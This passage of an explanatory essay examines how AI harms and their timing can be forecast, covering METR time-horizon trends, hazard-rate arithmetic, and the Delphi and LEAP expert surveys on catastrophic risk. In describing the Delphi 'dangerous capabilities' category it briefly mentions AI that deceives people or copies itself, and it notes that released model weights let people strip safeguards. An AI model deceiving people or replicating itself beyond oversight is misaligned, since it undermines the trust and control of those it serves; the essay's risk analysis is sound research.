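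The usual solution is to compare similar groups with and without AI, but this is difficult when AI reaches nearly everyone at about the same time. Temporary interruptions in access can help. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and researchers could compare a harm there with the same harm in France over that period. But many Italians could get around the block, and a month is too short to reveal slow effects.

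The harm from criminal uses of AI is even harder to estimate, because attackers do not report how often they try or which tools they use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to the number of people or organisations exposed, but had to label both "unclassifiable". Forecasters therefore have no reliable figure for AI's current contribution to these harms on which to base an estimate for 2030.

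### Harms without a unit

Fraud can be measured in money and war in deaths, but lost trust in elections, dependence on a chatbot and fear of speaking openly have no natural unit. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) point out in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* that data on AI harms are typically ordinal, meaning they rank cases without showing how far apart they are. A researcher may be confident that one harm is "severe" and another "moderate", but not that the first is three times as bad as the second. Adding such ratings, or multiplying them by the number of victims, therefore produces a figure with no clear meaning.

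Giudici and colleagues use statistics designed for rankings to show that harms to infrastructure, property and democracy are among the most concentrated in severe and frequent cases. These results can help a regulator set priorities, but not forecast how large any of the harms will be.

Surveys can measure trust, for instance by asking voters whether they believe that officials count votes honestly, but the harm may not be proportional to the fall in trust. A fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share who believe this might make little difference, whereas a fall from 55 to 45 percent could leave a losing candidate with enough support to reject the result. Economists sometimes ask people what they would pay to avoid such a loss of trust, but few people have had to put a dollar value on an honest election.

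It may not even be clear whether a change is harmful. Warnings about phone fraud, for example, can make people distrust callers who claim to be from their bank. That makes them safer from fraud, but they may also hang up when the bank really calls about a stolen card.

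## Why dates are hard to forecast

To estimate when a harm will occur, forecasters usually start from a trend in what AI can do. They measure an ability over a few years and extrapolate to when it will reach a level they consider dangerous. The most influential such trend is METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 100.

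### How METR measures the time horizon

The time horizon describes an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where "length" means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. People with about five years' relevant experience attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
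2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The curve has the form ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*, where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers that METR fits to each agent's results. When *p* is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

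Requiring higher reliability considerably shortens the tasks an agent can handle. Suppose doubling a task's length multiplies an agent's odds of success by 0.63. Three doublings then multiply the odds by 0.25, so an agent with odds of 4 to 1 (80 percent) on 1.5-hour tasks has even odds (50 percent) on 12-hour tasks. Those were roughly the longest task lengths any agent had reached at each success rate in early spring 2026.

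A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, and almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half.

### Reading off a date

The number of months until the horizon reaches a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target/current level). Extending both trends from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 gives these dates:

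| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |

The two trends give dates nine months apart for the nearer target and 21 months apart for the further one. An error in the current level matters less than an error in the doubling time, because it moves every date by the same amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

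The choice of period and tasks matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The update also changed the set of tasks. With the old set and largely the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131, so the change raised projected growth over two years from about 21-fold to about 48-fold. The November 2026 estimate uses harder tasks again.

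The forecast date also depends on the success threshold. If the 80 percent horizon is an eighth of the 50 percent horizon, it reaches any given target three doublings later, or 11 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one.

A forecast can look wrong and then right again as the measurements change. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours (95 percent interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, which is close to Cotra's original forecast.

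Many forecasters do not simply extrapolate the trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026, when the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would reach eight hours by September 2027. The median expert expected this in 2030, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with an accurate record in earlier tournaments, expected it in 2028. They may have been too cautious, since a new model doubled the 1.5-hour record before the survey closed, but there are good reasons not to rely on the trend completely.

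### Where the trend breaks down

METR has little data on long tasks. In January 2026 its set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, just as the best models were reaching that level.

The same increase in task length can also be harder for AI at one point on the scale than at another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress in earlier years may have come from AI moving quickly through this range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute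 that the overall growth has been exponential.

The pace also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent acceleration was mainly in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

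Gains from that method may slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, noted that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

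Results are weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

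The unit of measurement can change the trend. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at deciding which experiments to run. When it measured how much computing power a system needed to reach a given score, the recent doubling time was between 1.7 and 5.0 months. When it measured performance instead, the doubling time was 14.6 months (range 8.4 to 29.8).

AI also performs worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or about a year and a half at the faster rate. It would take longer if, as Naam argues, the internal horizon is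 also growing more slowly. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to convert scores from another index into time horizons, and some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible. But Hong (2026) also found that AI fell short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

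METR's trend is more reliable for forecasting software-driven cyberattacks than for forecasting the loss of office jobs. Many attacks resemble METR's tasks, because the attacker's program either gets into the system or doesn't.

### Sudden gains in single skills

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in performance on individual tasks, and a harm may depend on just one of those tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As models improve, individual tasks move from "never" to "always" at different times, and the average rises steadily.

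Sudden gains can come from gradual improvement. Suppose that an intrusion requires 50 steps in a row and the agent cannot recover from a mistake:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Someone who tested only the whole intrusion would see almost no improvement while the success rate per step rose to 90 percent, and then a sudden jump. Testing the steps separately would give earlier warning, but only if the tester knew which steps were necessary. An agent that learns to notice and correct its mistakes could also improve suddenly at the whole intrusion without getting better at the individual steps.

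Forecasters cannot use this method for a skill that requires a new idea, such as finding the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Ten months earlier, they could have seen from a chart of software tasks that models were improving, but they could not have used it to predict this result.

### Four scenarios to 2030

Bengio and colleagues thought progress until 2030 could plausibly plateau, slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically. They drew on four similar scenarios from the OECD. The table translates these scenarios into time horizons, starting from 27 hours in November 2026. The doubling times are illustrative and do not come from the OECD.

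| Scenario | Possible cause | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Developers run short of data or energy | None | 27 hours |
| Progress slows | Milder shortages, or less investment | 14 months | About 2 working months |
| Progress continues | The trend since 2019 holds | 7 months | About 1.7 working years |
| Progress accelerates | AI speeds up AI research | 3.6 months | About 170 working years |

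The highest figure is about 12,500 times the lowest. It assumes no acceleration beyond METR's latest estimate, so a forecaster could call 3.6 months "continuing" or "accelerating" depending on which past years they treat as normal. A horizon of 170 working years has little practical meaning, because nobody could time a person on such a task.

Progress may accelerate further because better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect, and Newsroom America reports its conclusion that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. The 3.6-month doubling time may already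 include some of the speed-up, in which case a forecaster who shortened it further would count that part twice.

Other methods do not remove the spread. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed them for RAND. Most aim to date artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review describes several weaknesses:

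- Surveys are sensitive to wording. Asking researchers about the full automation of labour, instead of machines that outperform people at every task, moved the median date by 69 years.
- Forecasting platforms need a resolution criterion that someone can check, which tends to make the target easier and the date earlier.
- Some models estimate when computers will match the brain's computing capacity, but estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude.
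- Extending a trend cannot reveal a breakthrough or a plateau in advance, and developers may train models for the same benchmarks that forecasters track.

The calibration of AGI forecasts is also hard to check, because almost none have resolved. Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from the shift of several forecasting methods toward earlier dates. But forecasters see the same new models and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

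### From capability to use

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these dates will be decades apart. Their main precedent is electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Organisations that adopt AI also have to change how they work, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and sometimes build new equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring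 adoption by counting users. In a 2024 survey they cite, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The opposing argument is that AI can spread quickly because it needs no new wiring. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Bengio and colleagues found that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. Agents can also spread quickly. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI, had more than a million agents, although security researchers found that people were directing much of the activity. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI could help organisations deploy it, which would further shorten the delay in adoption.

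The uptake of chatbots strongly suggests that individuals do not need decades to start using AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast a hospital or ministry can reorganise around it. AI's poor results on real work also give employers a reason to wait. Use of AI varies by country too, from more than half the population in some to probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

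Which side is right depends on the harm. Large job losses or a gradual loss of human influence would require thousands of organisations to change, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to expect them later than the capability trend suggests. But criminals don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate unreliable tools. Attackers were using the ARTEX hacking framework within about a month of its release in 2026. Slow adoption by defenders can make such harm worse, for example if a hospital takes a year to install AI security tools while a gang can start attacking with AI within a week.

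### Hazard rates

Some harms, such as a cyberattack that stops a country's payments for a week, could happen in any year. For these, estimating a hazard rate makes more sense than estimating a single date. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

If the hazard rate stays at *h* per year, the chance of getting through *t* years without the event is e^(−*ht*). This chance falls to one half after ln 2/*h* years, which is the median wait. The median wait is 69 years at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year and 693 years at 0.1 percent.

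Now suppose that the hazard starts at *h*₀ and grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *h*₀e^(*gt*). Adding up the hazard over time gives (*h*₀/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1). Setting this equal to ln 2 gives a median wait of ln(1 + *g* ln 2/*h*₀)/*g*:

| Growth rate of the hazard | Median wait from 1% a year | Median wait from 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 years | 693 years |
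| 0.25 (28% more each year) | 12 years | 21 years |
| 0.5 (65% more each year) | 7 years | 12 years |

If the risk stays constant, two people who disagree tenfold about its current level also disagree tenfold about the wait. If it grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, their estimates of the wait differ by less than five years. Halving that growth rate to 0.25 delays the event by about as much as cutting today's risk by nine-tenths. The growth rate may therefore matter more than whether the current risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

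Forecasters can learn very little about the hazard's growth rate from a few years without an event. With a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year, the chance of three years without an event is 97 percent if the hazard stays constant and 93 percent if it grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. Forecasters could look at smaller, more frequent events instead, such as hour-long payment outages, but the frequency of these may grow at a different rate.

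Capability trends are a poor basis for estimating how fast the risk of disaster grows. If the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every seven months, its continuous growth rate is about 1.2 a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate is about 2.3. Both are far above the rates in the table, but doubling task length may not double the chance of a disaster. Defenders improve too, and many attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the attacker's skill.

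The hazard may also stop growing. If it grows at a rate of 0.5 a year for five years and then levels off, the median wait is about 9 years when it starts at 1 percent a year and about 60 years when it starts at 0.1 percent, so the starting level again matters a great deal. Today's risk therefore matters much more to a forecast that assumes society will respond effectively within a few years than to one that assumes the danger will keep growing.

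### Wars, elections and released models

Many harms also need a trigger that trends in AI don't predict. Suppose that from 2027 AI could black out a large country for a week, but only an enemy at war would use it that way, and the chance of such a war starting is 3 percent a year. The median wait for the war would be about 23 years, so knowing whether the capability will arrive in early or late 2027 would hardly improve a forecast of when the blackout will happen.

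Elections have known dates, which makes the timing of some harms easier to predict. If someone fabricates a video of an American candidate, it will probably appear in the weeks before a vote, as one of Talarico did in Texas. Election results are harder to predict, and they can determine whether a government uses its surveillance systems against critics.

A developer can also change the situation in a day by releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. The decision to release them may depend on a competitor's plans, a new law or one executive's opinion. A thief could also release them.

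A forecast can change the date of the harm it predicts. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. If a forecaster warns of a disaster in 2028, governments slow development in response, and nothing happens, the forecast will look like a false alarm even if the disaster would have come without the slowdown. A forecast conditional on development continuing at its present pace would not be marked wrong in that case, but nobody could find out whether it was right.

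## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Loss records and capability trends cannot show how likely a large AI harm is, so forecasters also ask people for probabilities. The results of two large recent studies seem to conflict. In a Delphi study, experts gave one category of AI risk a 21.5 percent chance, within five years, of causing a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths. In a separate panel, the median answers imply only about a 15 percent chance, over roughly the same period, of an AI event that kills just 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

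### From judgement to a number

The simplest method is to ask many people and take the median or the mean, which partly cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. By the formula given earlier for correlated forecasters, 339 experts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Organisers therefore gain more by recruiting different kinds of people than by recruiting more of the same kind.

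The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them repeatedly to track how their opinions shift as AI changes. Panel members often give ranges as well as best guesses (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, but saw a one in four chance that the figure would be below 9 percent. A published median does not show experts' uncertainty about their own answers or the disagreement between experts, each of which accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts in the first three surveys.

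Experts who meet in person may defer to senior colleagues or avoid contradicting the majority. A Delphi study reduces this pressure by surveying experts anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. Those who disagree only because they read a definition differently can correct the misunderstanding. However, some may move their ratings toward the group's average just because they have seen it.

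Another approach is to choose people for the accuracy of their past forecasts. Most of LEAP's superforecasters ranked in the top 2 percent in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. This guards against relying on experts who know a subject well but are overconfident about its future. But superforecasters earned their records mainly on geopolitical questions that were resolved soon, and they may not be as good at predicting the effects of a new technology decades ahead.

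In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30 percent. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Prediction markets work poorly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect, and for other distant disasters, because traders would have to wait too long to be paid. If they can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in 24 years is worth only 31 cents today, even if the event is certain.

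When forecasters still disagree widely, researchers can ask them to work out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes such an exercise with 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, reports that the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. Much of the disagreement came from general views of the world, so new evidence about AI may not settle it.

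### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Noetel's Delphi study recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated the severity only of risks they knew well, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

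| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
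| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

For democracy, the catastrophic level was a global collapse or a lasting authoritarian takeover. For financial losses, $50 billion falls in a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion during testing because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

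Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm if companies and governments take no further measures against them. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity and how the estimates change if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with practical measures |
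|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether through misuse or a failure of the AI. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. The intervals show how much the averages might differ with another sample of similar experts, not how wrong such experts could be.

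Experts put the chance of catastrophe from loss of privacy at between 5 and 10 percent if practical measures are taken, and it was not among the five most severe risks. This category covers AI systems that leak or infer personal information. State surveillance is in a separate category, along with disinformation, and 22.1 percent of experts named that category among their three greatest concerns. The data breaches in Japan in 2026 already count as severe for privacy on the study's scale because they affected more than a million people, although AI's part in them is uncertain.

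The estimated chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 percent or higher for all 24 risks, even with practical measures. The researchers did not specify those measures, to avoid anchoring the answers, so experts may have imagined very different policies. The estimates fell most for risks that started high, perhaps because those risks are easier to reduce or because their estimates had more room to fall.

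### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters saw a one in four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

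These answers imply a hazard rate of roughly 3 to 5 percent a year until 2050, so the panel doesn't seem to expect the danger to keep growing along with AI's capabilities. Its members may think defences will keep up, or they may have chosen round numbers without working out the yearly rate.

Several questions asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these forecasts:

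| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same for 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15 percent by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent. Some experts who gave AI a high share thought it would be so involved in everything that a catastrophe that doesn't involve it is hard to imagine, so part of the risk they attributed to AI might exist even without it.

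The cybercrime forecasts look cautious. Reported losses grew about 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate they would reach $86 billion in 2031. Even the $70 billion forecast for the rapid scenario implies growth of only about 22 percent a year, though experts saw a one in four chance of $93 billion or more.

Only part of the difference between the two columns is the effect of faster AI progress. The forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, even though progress between 2027 and 2030 cannot change how much criminals stole in 2026. Experts presumably thought that a world on course for rapid progress would already have better AI, and perhaps more crime, in 2026.

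The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, currently puts two of them, China and Russia, in that category. The median expert expects little change by 2040, but if AI progresses rapidly, gives a roughly 25 percent chance of at least four authoritarian states and a 5 percent chance of at least five. Panelists with higher forecasts argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

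Experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not meet the resolution criterion, because Anthropic had already released both models, although someone who had predicted that governments would soon begin restricting advanced AI might reasonably feel vindicated.

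### Why the two studies differ

The panel's 15 percent comes from multiplying the experts' 62 percent by the one in four chance that the event happens by 2031. The result is approximate because the product of two medians is not necessarily the median of the answers individual experts would have given.

LEAP and the Delphi study both use a $100 billion threshold for financial loss, but LEAP's threshold for deaths is 50, while the Delphi study's is more than a million. Any single AI-driven event that meets either of these Delphi thresholds would therefore also count for LEAP. LEAP's probability should be higher, yet it is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The gap looks even larger when the Delphi risks are combined. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or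 about 85 percent.

But the risks are not independent. Noetel did not ask experts for a combined probability and expects catastrophes to be correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the categories overlap, so nobody should combine their probabilities into one figure. For example, if two states rushed to build AI-designed biological weapons and one of the weapons escaped, the disaster could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 percent.

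That is still above LEAP's 15 percent, probably in part because the Delphi study includes intangible harms. A lasting authoritarian takeover could count as catastrophic in that study without killing 50 people or doing measurable financial damage.

The Delphi study also let experts count harm that accumulated over time, whereas LEAP's question was about an event. One Delphi expert treated $20 billion a year in harm from false information as catastrophic, or $100 billion over five years, and argued that scams worldwide already cost more. If harm is counted this way, a catastrophe is almost certain and may not require anything new to happen. Another expert asked whether to count all harm or only the part that AI adds, and a reader of the researchers' post *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* raised a similar question.

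How the researchers summarised the answers also matters, because the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. If six of ten experts put a risk at 2 percent, three at 30 percent and one at 80 percent, the median is 2 percent but the mean is 18.2 percent. Delphi experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, so a few very worried experts can raise that mean considerably.

Finally, the studies asked different people. The Delphi participants specialised in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field. People often choose to study a danger because it worries them. LEAP's experts include economists and computer scientists who don't specialise in risk. However, LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts for the 50-death event, so the difference isn't simply that specialists exaggerate and generalists don't. Researchers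 could put both sets of questions to the same group to find out how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the people.

### How wording changes the answer

Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. The survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would choose that scenario in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised how the institute presented the results.

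Two experts can predict the same share of votes for a scenario but give it very different chances of winning, so the predicted share is not a probability. An expert who answers "23 percent" might be sure that 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario and that most will choose another, which leaves the rapid scenario almost no chance of winning the vote. Another expert could give the same answer after estimating a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. The institute has since corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

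This error could also have affected how people used the later forecasts. To combine the forecasts of catastrophe in the slow and rapid scenarios into one overall probability, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. The survey did not ask for those probabilities, but a reader could mistake the 23 percent for one of them.

The format of an answer can matter far more. The same critique cites a 2023 survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other probabilities, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. People may rarely think of writing a number as small as 0.00001 percent unless the format prompts them to. Such a large effect is only possible for very rare events, so it casts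 much less doubt on the 62 percent for a 50-death event than on the forecasts of human extinction.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. They begin with legitimacy, arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it should give the companies and users who benefit from these models a better reason than a forecaster's intuition.

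Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No past event resembles human extinction caused by AI closely enough for this. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with a physical theory of how size relates to frequency. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which there is no such theory. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to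 zero.

A good record on other questions does not show whose judgement to trust about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 and could still have an excellent record. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two forecasters apart would take about a trillion forecasts by the Brier score, or about 100 million by the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

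The logarithmic score may encourage overestimates. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who puts a tiny risk at 1 percent receives almost no penalty if it doesn't. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters.

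Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, provided the criteria measure something important. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Both agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan also co-wrote LEAP's first report, which mostly concerns milestones and adoption.

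Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus at the time, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful for policy. Stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who has been accurate about AI progress, and it can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Such checks are useful for milestones but weak for extinction, as the calculation about the two forecasters shows.

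A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is also hard to justify the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they focus on reasons the estimates might be too high. That burden of proof is a defensible political principle, but it does not show that the risk is low. The essay recommends policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments should not also require policies to work if the risk is high.

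Noetel argues that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and aviation can base estimates on component tests and accident records, which Delphi experts do not have for most AI catastrophes. Regulators could still reach the same decision if the experts' figures were ten times too high, since few would accept a 1 percent chance of a million deaths. The argument for costly restrictions becomes much weaker if the figures might be ten thousand times too high.

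Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies most strongly to extinction and other unprecedented catastrophes. It applies much less to cybercrime losses, because forecasters have years of data and will learn the result within a few years. The 50-death event is in between, because industrial accidents and software failures offer some guidance, but forecasters still have to judge how often AI will cause them.

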